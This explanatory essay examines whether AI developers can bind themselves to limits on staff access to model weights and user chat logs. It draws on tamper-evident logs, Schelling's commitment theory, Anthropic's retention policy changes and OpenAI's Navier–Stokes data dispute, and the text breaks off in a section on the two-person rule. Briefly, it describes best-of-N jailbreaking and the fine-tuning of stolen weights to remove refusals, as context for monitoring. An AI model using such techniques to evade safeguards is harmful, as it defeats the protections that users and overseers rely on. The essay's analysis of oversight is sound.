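# Can an AI developer credibly restrict its own access to models and logs?

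## What it would take for a developer to bind itself

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic promise to limit which of their own staff may access their models and customers' conversations with those models. But each developer also controls the systems that enforce these limits and employs the people who maintain them, so it can lift the limits itself. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is unable to gain access or just hasn't wanted to yet.

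These promises are important because few rules directly govern what a chatbot company may do with what people confide in it (Axios, *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, 2026).

### What the company holds, and who needs it

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. They are stored in files that can be copied and moved like any others. Someone with a copy and enough computers can run the model unmonitored, or train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The research organisation RAND warned in 2024 that an attacker who took the weights would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

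Some staff need the weights to do their jobs, namely the researchers who train the next version and the engineers who load the model onto the servers that answer customers. Most others only need to send the model prompts and read its replies, which doesn't require a copy of the weights. This makes weights easier to guard than a company's research know-how, which leaks through conversations and glimpsed screens. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers. But the company must still control who can use the model. A newsletter commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Reaching a model is less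 serious than stealing its weights, but it is still access that the company meant to deny.

Conversation logs are the stored prompts and model outputs. People ask chatbots about their health, money, work and relationships, so the logs can be more intimate than a search history. Developers have ordinary reasons to open them. OpenAI says it may access logs from its consumer services to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or troubleshoot the product, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. By default, Anthropic's employees cannot see consumer chats unless a user agrees to share one as feedback or the Trust & Safety team needs to enforce the usage policy.

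Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared the terms of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) and found that all five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini warns users of this in the chat interface. OpenAI's terms extend this access to outside service providers. After contractors described the personal information they could see in Meta's chatbot conversations, Meta told Fortune (2025) that it has "strict policies" on access for employees and contractors.

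Christakis writes that users cannot tell who sees what, though he did not find widespread abuse. Loose access could let an employee look up a former partner, or a product team read a customer's plans for a rival product.

Reading a conversation and training a model on it are separate acts, and companies make separate promises about them. A customer who is told that a company will not train on her data still doesn't know who may read it. OpenAI does not train on ChatGPT's temporary chats, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and someone could open the copy while it exists. A company can also train on chats without any employee reading them.

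### Encryption, access controls and access logs

A developer can restrict access to data by encrypting it, which means scrambling it with a key, a long secret number, so that anyone without the key can't read it. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they encrypt customer data "at rest" (on the disk) and "in transit" (on the network). This protects data on a stolen disk, but it doesn't restrict anyone who can use the key. Since Anthropic's reviewers can read a chat that needs review, Anthropic's systems must be able to decrypt it. A company can also divide a key among several holders, in an arrangement called a threshold scheme, so that no holder can use it alone.

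An access control is a software rule that checks who is asking, and sometimes why, before it releases anything. An access log records who opened protected data or weights, when and why. OpenAI says that it logs all access to user content. A log helps only after the event, and only if somebody reads it. Whoever administers the log may also be able to edit it, so engineers have devised tamper-evident logs, which let anyone who kept an earlier fingerprint of the log detect later changes.

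These tools are a self-held safeguard when the company they restrict runs them and can change them. Whether such a safeguard works depends on whom it has to restrain.

### Five parties

A hypothetical company encrypts its customers' chats. Its reviewers can open a chat only after a user reports it or an automatic filter flags it, and the system logs every access. Five parties might want to bypass these controls.

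An outside attacker who steals the disks gets only unreadable data. The software stops a lone employee from reading an ex-partner's chats if nothing has flagged them. Employees who collude have a better chance, because one can file a false abuse report, another can open the chat, and the log will show a routine review. Management can get access without deception by changing the rule. Within days, it can have engineers add a new group to the access list, let that group read what it likes, and restore the old list. Every access in the log will have complied with the rule in force that day. A state that has power over the company can order management to do the same, and may forbid it to tell anyone.

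So the software that stops the thief and the lone snoop does not restrain management. Auditors face the same problem. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the board that oversees US company audits, requires auditors to treat management as a separate risk, because managers can override controls that "otherwise may appear to be operating effectively", or direct employees to do it for them. The standard also covers collusion, in which several people who agree on a story can give a careful auditor persuasive evidence that the controls worked when they did not.

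Rules for AI developers tend to address disloyal staff rather than management. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large developers, asks them to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", in the summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). "Internal" covers employees, but "unauthorized" nearly exempts management, which does the authorising. The European Union's code of practice has companies state which threat actors, including insiders, their security should stop, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. In security, though, an insider threat usually means a person who betrays the company. The formal insider-threat programmes that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce at the third of their five security levels are also meant to protect the company. A customer who worries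 about the company itself needs a definition of "insider" that includes management.

### When a promise binds

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how a person can make others believe a threat or promise that he may later prefer to drop. His answer was a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. Announcing the limit achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet, she has to believe the limit.

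Schelling wrote mainly about rivals, but part of the essay is about promises, which people need whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Chatbot users need such a promise because they hand over their text before the company decides what to do with it.

Schelling's examples suggest three things that can hold a company to its word. One is making the promise impossible to break. A bank's time lock keeps everyone out of the vault, including the manager, and some trucks carried a sign saying that the alarm and lock were "not subject to the driver's control". Schelling lists both as defences against threats, since there is little point in threatening someone who cannot open the lock. Similarly, a state gains little by pressuring a company that has no means of access, at least until it orders the company to build one. The bank could have the time lock removed next month, but the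 lock only needs to hold overnight. A more drastic method is to destroy what people might be tempted to use. Schelling wrote that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to ruin its usefulness. An AI company does something similar when it agrees to zero data retention, a contract term under which it does not store prompts or outputs after answering.

Alternatively, the developer may be able to break its promise but be worse off if it does. For companies, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", because nobody would lend to or contract with a firm that was immune to lawsuits. Lecture notes by the political scientist Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, list reducing one's freedom of action and changing one's future payoffs among the ways to gain credibility.

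A commitment can also hold because a breach would be visible to someone who can respond. Schelling borrowed the image of a jeweller's plate-glass window, which anyone can break, but not without an uproar. AI companies mostly pledge their reputation, which works this way. But Schelling was firm that a pledge of reputation is unavailable where the outcome is secret or nobody can observe it. This limit applies to chat logs, because users cannot see when somebody opens their chats.

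Whether the threat of a loss deters a breach depends on both the size of the loss and the chance of discovery. If a breach is worth G to the company, would cost it L once known, and is discovered with probability p, the threat deters it only when p × L is greater than G. For example, if looking at a customer's research is worth $1 million and exposure would cost $100 million, any chance of exposure above 1% is enough. If there is no chance of exposure, no penalty is large enough.

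Schelling also warns that a commitment to an outsider may only move the negotiation to that outsider, since the seller in his example could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. A developer that deposits its keys with a custodian (whoever holds data, weights or keys on someone else's behalf) is bound only as far as the custodian has reasons to refuse it. Vague terms, he adds, weaken a commitment because they let a party argue its way out. One of OpenAI's permitted purposes, "Troubleshoot issues affecting the product experience", is sensible to allow but would cover reading a great many chats.

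### Four questions for any safeguard

These conditions turn into four questions that one can put to any developer's promise.

1. Who holds the data and the keys? If the developer has both, access is never impossible for it, only forbidden.
2. Who can change the rule? An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on users' chats unless a safety review flagged them, the user reported them, or the user opted in. Anthropic reversed its policy in September 2025, as Christakis recounts in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, and joined the other large providers in training on consumer chats by default, with an opt-out. The promise lasted as long as its author wanted it to.
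3. Who would notice a breach? Users can read a new policy and leave. Management's Tuesday in the invented company leaves them nothing to read.
4. What would a breach cost, and who would collect? A fine, a lawsuit and a lost contract all need somebody with both the evidence and the standing to act.

Christakis calls today's consumer protections "overwhelmingly promise-based" and wants to replace them with "constraint-based" ones, in which the system's design limits what insiders can do. The distinction is useful but a little too sharp. A contract with heavy damages and an outside inspector is still a promise, and it may restrain management better than an encryption scheme when the company's own engineers hold the keys.

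The third question raises a further difficulty, because preventing access is different from proving that none took place. A company might keep every employee out of a customer's chats for years and have no way to prove it. An access log with no entry for a given chat is proof only to someone who already believes that the log is complete, that nobody edited it, and that no backup copy or debugging tool offers another way in. Even a perfect log would only record access, not prevent it.

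Outsiders can verify little on their own. Christakis worked from policies, help pages and screens, and expressly did not claim to audit what happens inside the providers' systems. Professional auditors get more access. OpenAI tells business customers that it has completed a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a company's security controls. But the PCAOB, writing about the older field of financial auditing, concedes that "absolute assurance is not attainable" and that auditors are not trained to authenticate the documents they receive.

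Schelling's solution was to base the bargain on something the other side can observe, even if that is not what it cares about. For example, an employer who cannot measure a salesman's effort pays him a commission on sales. Similarly, a customer can sometimes check who has the key or which software a server is running, but she cannot see whether someone has looked at a chat. A developer that wants her to believe its promises would do better to make them about the things she can check.

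## Anthropic's retained conversations: reviewers and access logs

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners, and required all users of both to let it store their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. The storage rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their chats. It affected organisations that had arranged for zero data retention, either with Anthropic directly or through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock.

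Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) reports that the rule overrides existing zero-retention agreements for traffic to these models. This affected only customers who chose to use them. Anthropic's servers rejected Fable requests from organisations that still had zero retention, and the old agreements continued to cover the older models, according to the lawyer Richard Lutkus's *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (2026). Many businesses kept zero retention and went without the new model, the newsletter The Batch reported in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation also declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5, because that would have exposed its private test questions.

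Anthropic says it retains conversations because some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A single variation may look harmless, and software that discards each request after answering it can't detect the pattern. Anthropic says state espionage and data extortion campaigns also show up only across many requests. Its later announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, adds that attackers spread their work over several accounts and sometimes use credentials stolen from legitimate customers.

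This is a good argument for keeping chats for a while. It doesn't justify 30 days specifically, and Anthropic speaks only of "a meaningful period of time". It also doesn't show that people need to read much, since software does the scanning. Anthropic argues for human reviewers on the grounds that they can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms.

### The promised restrictions

Anthropic's help page *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the rules for the stored chats. By default, no Anthropic staff can read them. Only a small set of approved reviewers may review a chat, and only through a "controlled access path", for example after an automated system has flagged it for potential harm. A "tamper-proof log" records every access, and reviewers cannot suppress or modify it. According to Forrester's summary, Anthropic also says it won't train new models on the data or use it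 for anything other than safety.

Anthropic automatically deletes the chats after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. According to The Batch, Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged material for up to two years. The terms for Claude's Slack app, in Anthropic's *Data retention policy*, set the same limit for flagged prompts and their outputs, but allow up to seven years for the scores assigned by automated filters.

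Much depends on which chats are flagged, because reviewers can read flagged chats and Anthropic keeps them longer. Anthropic decides what its filters flag and, as The Batch points out, has not published the specific criteria.

At launch, Anthropic referred customers to a technical white paper, which Lutkus names as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. Anthropic said the paper covers the privacy controls and the threat model for retained data, meaning the attackers and accidents the controls should withstand. Forrester says it also covers the uses of the data and the cases in which Anthropic keeps it past 30 days.

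The controls described on the help page restrict employees, but not the managers who draw up the list, adjust the filters and run the log. Anthropic promises that reviewers cannot modify the log, but the promise does not cover the log's administrators.

### How a tamper-evident log works

"Tamper-proof" is a strong word for any log. In its technical documentation Anthropic uses the more accurate "tamper-evident".

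The basic tool is a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short number called its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a slightly different text gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, no one can feasibly find a second text that matches a given fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

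h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0). Each fingerprint depends on every entry so far, so the latest one represents the whole log.

A toy example shows how this catches an alteration. Suppose H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits, with 0 as the starting fingerprint. A reviewer opens chats number 12, 45, 30 and 8. The first fingerprint is 12, and the second is 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, which leaves 29. The reviewer had no legitimate reason to open chat 45, so he later changes that entry to 46.

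| Entry | Chat opened | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45, changed to 46 | 29 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 39 | 88 |

If he edits only the entry, anyone who repeats the sum will no longer get the stored 29. If he also recalculates the later fingerprints, the log ends in 88, and a customer who wrote down 39 will know that somebody has changed it. With this toy function, he could still hide the edit by also changing the last entry from 8 to 59, which brings the total back to 39. Cryptographers design real hash functions to prevent this.

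But if nobody outside the company wrote down the 39, an auditor who arrives later will find nothing wrong, because the new chain is consistent. Whoever controls the whole log can rewrite it from any point onwards. A hash chain therefore restrains the company only once an outsider holds an earlier fingerprint, and it protects only the entries that fingerprint covers. The company can regularly send fingerprints to an external timestamping service, which engineers call anchoring. The software behind OpenIntent's *verifiable logs* includes this option.

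A plain chain is also slow to check. To confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a million, a customer may have to recalculate up to a million fingerprints, and she would need everybody else's entries to do it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four entries, then

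root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company supplies d and H(a, b). The customer hashes the entry herself to get c, combines it with d, combines H(a, b) with the result, and compares the answer with the root she already holds. For a log of four entries, she needs two hashes from the company. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so an entry in a log of a million takes about 20 (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes with the usual 32-byte hashes.

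This is an inclusion proof. A consistency proof, built from the same tree, shows that today's log extends last month's without changing any old entries.

### What a customer can check

Some of Anthropic's customers can now make these checks. An optional service called *Access Transparency* sends eligible organisations a log entry whenever an Anthropic employee views their content. Each entry gives the time, the message's identifier, the employee's team and a code for the reason, such as "safety_review", but not the employee's name.

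In June the customer had to trust this feed. By 22 November Anthropic had added a trial version of a transparency log for each organisation, which is a signed record that allows only additions. The customer can check the log's inclusion and consistency proofs on her own computers. If she saves the signed fingerprints as they arrive, she provides the outside check that a hash chain needs, and Anthropic's management could not delete or reword an entry without leaving her evidence of the change. This is unusually strong for an arrangement that the company runs itself.

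She does have to check the log herself. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often run some of the checks and assume they have verified the log. Even a full set of proofs establishes only that the operator has kept the log honestly. Somebody still has to read the entries and judge whether they look suspicious, and "safety_review" gives her little basis for judging.

Few users have this option. Access Transparency covers Anthropic's programming interface and some use of Claude Code, its coding tool. It excludes the consumer plans, the company's own Claude Enterprise seats, and the versions of Claude that Amazon and Google operate. Anthropic says the service "records access; it does not grant or restrict it", and events may take two business days to arrive.

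### Access that nobody records

A hash chain cannot reveal an access that was never logged. Anthropic says its internal tools for reaching covered content emit an event on each view, and that an empty feed means no human at the company has viewed the content. The second claim follows only if those tools are the only way to reach the content, because every proof would still pass if an engineer opened a backup instead.

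A customer could ask Anthropic to open one of her chats and then check whether the access log records it, but this would test only the official route. If she manages her own encryption key, her cloud provider's log of the key's use gives her a partial cross-check. However, Anthropic's systems briefly cache keys, so a single reading of a chat may not appear separately in that log either.

Most automated processing also does not appear in the feed. Anthropic's filters scan the content in a pipeline that the company says gives no person interactive access. The documentation does not specify whether an employee would trigger an event by reading a filter's summary of a chat without opening the chat.

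Entries can also go missing by accident, as happened at OpenAI. OpenAI says its engineers split a large piece of software into smaller services in November 2025, and one of them lacked a setting it needed to publish audit-log events, so those events were lost. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of events. It opened an incident only on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the gap. Engineers then found the cause and deployed a fix in a little over two hours.

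The gap affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of access keys and the addition of users. OpenAI reconstructed part of the record from other data, but it permanently lost the details of who took each action, including their internet addresses, because it had not stored them anywhere else. It has since added alarms for unexpected drops in volume and a second store for those details.

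These were records of what customers' own staff and software did in their accounts, not of OpenAI employees reading chats. The same fault would be more worrying in a log of staff access. A customer who has just created a key expects to see an entry for it and can complain if there is none, but she doesn't know when an Anthropic reviewer opens one of her chats, so she can't tell if an entry is missing. The gap could therefore last much longer than three months, and a company that wanted one could later describe it as a migration error.

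### Changes to the policy since June

Anthropic can change the restrictions because it wrote them. The Hacker News user lebovic, in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, shared the help page as it stood on 9 June. By 26 July, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* was more loosely worded, and by 23 October the references to the white paper were also gone.

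| | 9 June | 26 July | 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a chat | Only if flagged for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled path, "for example" if flagged for "potential harm" | As in July |
| Export, copying and downloading | Reviewers' tools prevent all three | No mention | No mention |
| Grounds for keeping a chat past 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal duty | An automated flag or a legal duty | As in July |
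| White paper | Linked | Linked | No link |

Adding "for example" is the most important of these edits because it turns a complete list of grounds for access into a set of examples. Keeping whatever a filter flags is also broader than keeping what belongs to an investigation. The edits don't show that Anthropic's practice changed. Its tools may still prevent copying, and the new text may only describe more accurately what reviewers already did. But a customer who relied on the June wording can no longer find it on the page, and because all three versions give 9 June as the policy's starting date, a new reader would have no reason to suspect that the wording had changed.

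Anthropic has also changed its listed reasons for access. In June, the documentation for Anthropic's *Access Transparency* listed two reason codes, called the set "closed", and stated that Anthropic would preserve a chat beyond the normal period only after a human had reviewed it. On 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company added two codes for preserved content and said, as a clarification, that an automated system could also start the preservation. The set is still "closed", in the sense that Anthropic will update the page if it adds another code.

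Some changes have favoured customers, including the transparency log. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers using the Fable models also have zero retention again until the company introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme that lets customers store the data themselves. Anthropic "may modify or withdraw" this arrangement too. Large customers can protect themselves better by having the restrictions written into their contracts, which Anthropic can't edit alone, and anyone relying on a help page would do well to save a copy.

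### Why self-held logs are still worth keeping

A log that management could bypass can still deter everyone below management. A reviewer who looks up an acquaintance gains little and could lose his job over an entry he can't erase. His employer shares the customer's interest in catching him, because a snooping scandal would drive away customers. Cloud providers sold logs of this kind before AI developers did. Google Cloud introduced its version for customers who wanted to monitor Google's administrators as they monitored their own.

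Logs also help people who investigate later. Each Access Transparency event includes the ID of the message the reviewer opened, so a customer who has kept her own records can find the exact request and demand an explanation. A manager who used a pretext to have reviewers read her chats would leave entries that a court or a whistleblower could find, unless he also arranged for the access to bypass the log.

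An investigator can use only what the company recorded at the time. Anthropic announced in June that it had "instituted" logging of all human access to the retained data, and Lutkus asked whether the company had tracked such access before then.

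## OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes dispute: proving that nobody looked

In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, asked OpenAI whether its new model had had access to his unpublished work or had learned from it in training. He had spent about a year privately studying equations of fluid flow with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and they had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI then solved a closely related and more famous problem in a few days.

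The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. The Euler equations are a simpler version that ignores viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. On 15 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained a proof that the Euler equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

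According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million award. It put a new internal model to work on all the open ones. By 5 September its AI agents, too, had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with a smooth outside force.

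Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI the next day and asked about his Codex sessions. OpenAI's staff told him that the model had not looked up user data. He asked again about training but "did not get an answer", he wrote in a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

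### OpenAI's statements

On 8 September OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. OpenAI has thus firmly denied the worst suspicion, that somebody on the project opened Buckmaster's drafts and gave them to the agents.

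The denials cover only access for this project, so they would still be true if a safety reviewer had opened one of the sessions to investigate abuse, or an outside contractor had read one for another reason. OpenAI's terms allow for both. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action alleging that third-party companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. There is no public evidence that any such reader passed mathematics to the project.

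In the same announcement, OpenAI conceded that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. De-identifying data means removing names and other identifying details. This protects someone who has told a chatbot about an illness, but it does little to protect a mathematician, whose idea is just as useful without a name attached.

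A day later OpenAI sent the New York Times a stronger statement. As Smithsonian Magazine reports, the company said "categorically" that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system, including through training.

That statement covers the two months from early July, including the August breakthrough, the most valuable thing in the drafts. It leaves out most of the year-long project, including months when the pair worked through the literature and strengthened earlier results. It also leaves out anything Alpöge typed and any use of OpenAI's other products.

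The concession and the stronger statement can therefore both be true. A conversation may take more than two months to get from Codex into a training run, in which case OpenAI could be sure about recent prompts and unsure about older ones. That would be a good reason for the time limit, but an outsider would need the dates of the training data to confirm it. The dates for the new model alone, which OpenAI had been training only since 28 August, might not be enough, because developers often build a new model on an older one or train it on an older one's output.

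### The evidence on each side

Buckmaster is suspicious because OpenAI started work after rumours of his progress had spread, and because it used a smooth outside force, an approach he says almost nobody else was pursuing. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he wrote that when he heard the word "forced", "it was a bright red flag".

Both have possible innocent explanations. The rumour could explain the timing even if nobody opened a chat. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, writes that in computer security, a rumour of a flaw in a program can now be enough for people to set agents looking for it. He asks whether the same has become true of mathematics.

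Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the method in earlier research. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet and that OpenAI's paper discusses the two men's work. OpenAI also says it assigned every official version of the problem to at least one group of agents, and two of the four versions permit an outside force.

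OpenAI's main evidence is that the proofs differ. Its agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge used one. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's. The differences are good evidence that nobody copied a draft step by step, but weaker evidence against influence, because a model that had picked up only the hint that smooth forcing was promising could still have written a very different proof.

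OpenAI also offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used, which could reveal whether someone had pasted in an unpublished argument. Checking them would take some work, because OpenAI's staff used Codex to combine the most useful insights from different groups of agents into new prompts. A reader might have to trace an idea back through the 2.7 million messages that the agents sent while solving the problem. Even a complete set of prompts would not show what the model had learned in training.

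### What would prove that nobody looked

Outsiders can check OpenAI's mathematics far more easily than its denial. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's assurances about user data are "unverifiable from outside".

To prove that nobody opened the drafts, OpenAI would need a complete access log that it could not have altered after the dispute began. It could presumably search its existing log for the two mathematicians' accounts, but finding nothing would prove little unless an outsider held earlier fingerprints of the log.

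The outsider would also need to receive fingerprints often. Suppose OpenAI had sent one every Monday and an employee had opened a draft on Tuesday 1 September. The company could have deleted the log entry at any time before Monday 7 September without leaving a trace. Buckmaster first wrote to OpenAI on Thursday 3 September, so it would still have had several days to delete the entry after hearing from him. With hourly fingerprints, it would have had to delete the entry within the hour, before he had complained.

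It is harder to show that the log is complete, because it would have to cover every way staff or software could reach the drafts. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, and if any of them could reach stored chats, it could have read the drafts without anyone's involvement. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents. A log of human access alone, such as the one Anthropic offers its customers, could not confirm this.

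An inspector could plant test files among the stored chats, have staff and agents open them by each known route, and see whether every access appeared in the log. This would find gaps in the logging of known routes, but would miss any route that nobody had mentioned. The inspector would have to work inside the company, because an outsider cannot list its internal tools.

Even then, the log would not record what people told one another. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. If it had, it may well have spread by word of mouth. A clean log would show that nobody took the idea from OpenAI's stored chats, but the idea could still have come from the two mathematicians some other way.

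### Whether the drafts entered training

The access log would not show whether OpenAI had trained on the drafts, which was Buckmaster's second question. The first thing to check is what type of account he used. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data, but users of personal accounts have to opt out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Live Science found it unclear which type Buckmaster had used.

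Buckmaster could publish his account type and training setting, with dates, or allow OpenAI to do so. An enterprise account or an early opt-out would make training on the drafts much less likely but would not rule it out, because an opt-out applies only to new conversations. Under OpenAI's rules, rating an answer may also release the whole conversation for training, even if the user has opted out.

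To settle the matter, OpenAI would need a record of which data went into each training run. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists user-provided information among its sources and says the company may use different types of information at different stages. A chat might serve as text for the model to imitate, as a rating of an answer, or as material for a practice problem. Willison complains that he can't tell what an AI company means when it says it uses his data to "improve model performance". A record that covered only the first use could be accurate and still omit drafts that were used in one of the other ways.

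To create such a record, the company's software could compute a fingerprint of each conversation before names are removed, then attach it to everything later made from that conversation, including paraphrases and practice problems. For each training run, the company would list all the fingerprints in numerical order and deposit a fingerprint of the whole list with an outsider.

Because the list is in order, the company can prove that something is absent from it. Suppose the list is 12, 29, 40, 88, and one of Buckmaster's sessions has the fingerprint 33. The company can prove that 33 is not on the list by showing that 29 and 40 are next to each other. With a Merkle tree, it can do this without revealing the rest of the list.

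An inspector would still have to confirm that the list is in order and that it matches the data the company's computers actually read. The inspector would also have to do this for any earlier model whose weights or output went into the new one.

If OpenAI did not keep such labels, Buckmaster could supply the drafts and an inspector could search the training data for passages from them. Critics of the company proposed something like this and pointed to OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data. This search would find copied passages, but it could miss an argument that another model had reworded.

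De-identification makes all of this harder. It is meant to stop anyone from connecting training data with the customer it came from, and it stops the customer just as effectively. Keeping labels on the data would weaken that protection somewhat, unless someone outside the company held the list matching labels to accounts.

### Whether the drafts made a difference

An OpenAI employee who had not worked on the proof argued in a public online discussion that the company could not feasibly prove that the pair's data had made no difference, just as it could not prove that the phase of the moon had made none. The employee said OpenAI would have to identify the data, train several very large models, and have them all attempt the Navier–Stokes problem until the results were statistically significant.

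The experiment would be very expensive. OpenAI's representatives said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science. At that price, if OpenAI trained ten models with the drafts and ten without, one attempt by each would cost $300 million in total, plus the cost of training them. And if all twenty solved the problem, the experiment would still not show whether the drafts had helped the original model solve it sooner.

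Critics replied that OpenAI could first check whether the data had entered training at all. If it never did, it can't have influenced the model through training, and the experiment is unnecessary. The critics are right that this question comes first, and existing records may be enough to answer it. The comparison with the moon is also poor, because training on a text is a known way to influence a model.

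The employee's argument becomes stronger if the drafts turn up in the training data. A few conversations among a vast number may not have affected the proof, and a list of training data can't show how much influence they had. The employee doubted that the conversations had mattered, but did not know whether OpenAI had trained on them and thought the company would need the mathematicians' help to find out. Records could therefore show that OpenAI had not trained on the drafts, but not that its proof depended on them.

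### Calls for an outside review

Live Science reports that Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how OpenAI's work began. No news coverage up to early December 2026 indicates that one has taken place.

Another mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, had spent months discussing a research problem with ChatGPT before OpenAI announced on 1 August that its model had solved a related one, using the approach he had taken. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he made a simpler request, asking OpenAI whether his chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. He says OpenAI replied in one line that this had not happened.

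Thom now considers that answer unjustifiably broad, particularly since OpenAI was less certain about Buckmaster's data. He had switched off training on his chats only on 29 June, which didn't cover earlier chats. He doesn't claim proof that OpenAI used them, but wants the company to explain the basis for its denial. It could start by telling him which records it searched, for which accounts and over which dates.

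## The two-person rule, from nuclear weapons and the NSA to model weights

A two-person rule should stop anyone from opening something alone, while an access log only shows afterwards who opened it. AI companies use the rule mainly to protect model weights. The US military was using it decades earlier to guard nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear weapons

US military rules require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who knows nothing about warheads can't act as the second person for a technician repairing one.

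Launching a Minuteman missile takes more than two people. Two officers share each underground control centre, where the launch keys are in a safe with two locks, one for each officer. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both keys at once, and a second control centre normally has to send the same command. Even if all four officers conspired, they would need an unlocking code, which their superiors hold and send only with a launch order.

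These precautions restrain the crews but not the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The officers who pass the order down check whether it is authentic but not whether it is justified. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to serve on a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

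### The NSA after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. He had worked as a system administrator. Administrators keep computers running, so they can often open files they have no reason to read. That June the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators.

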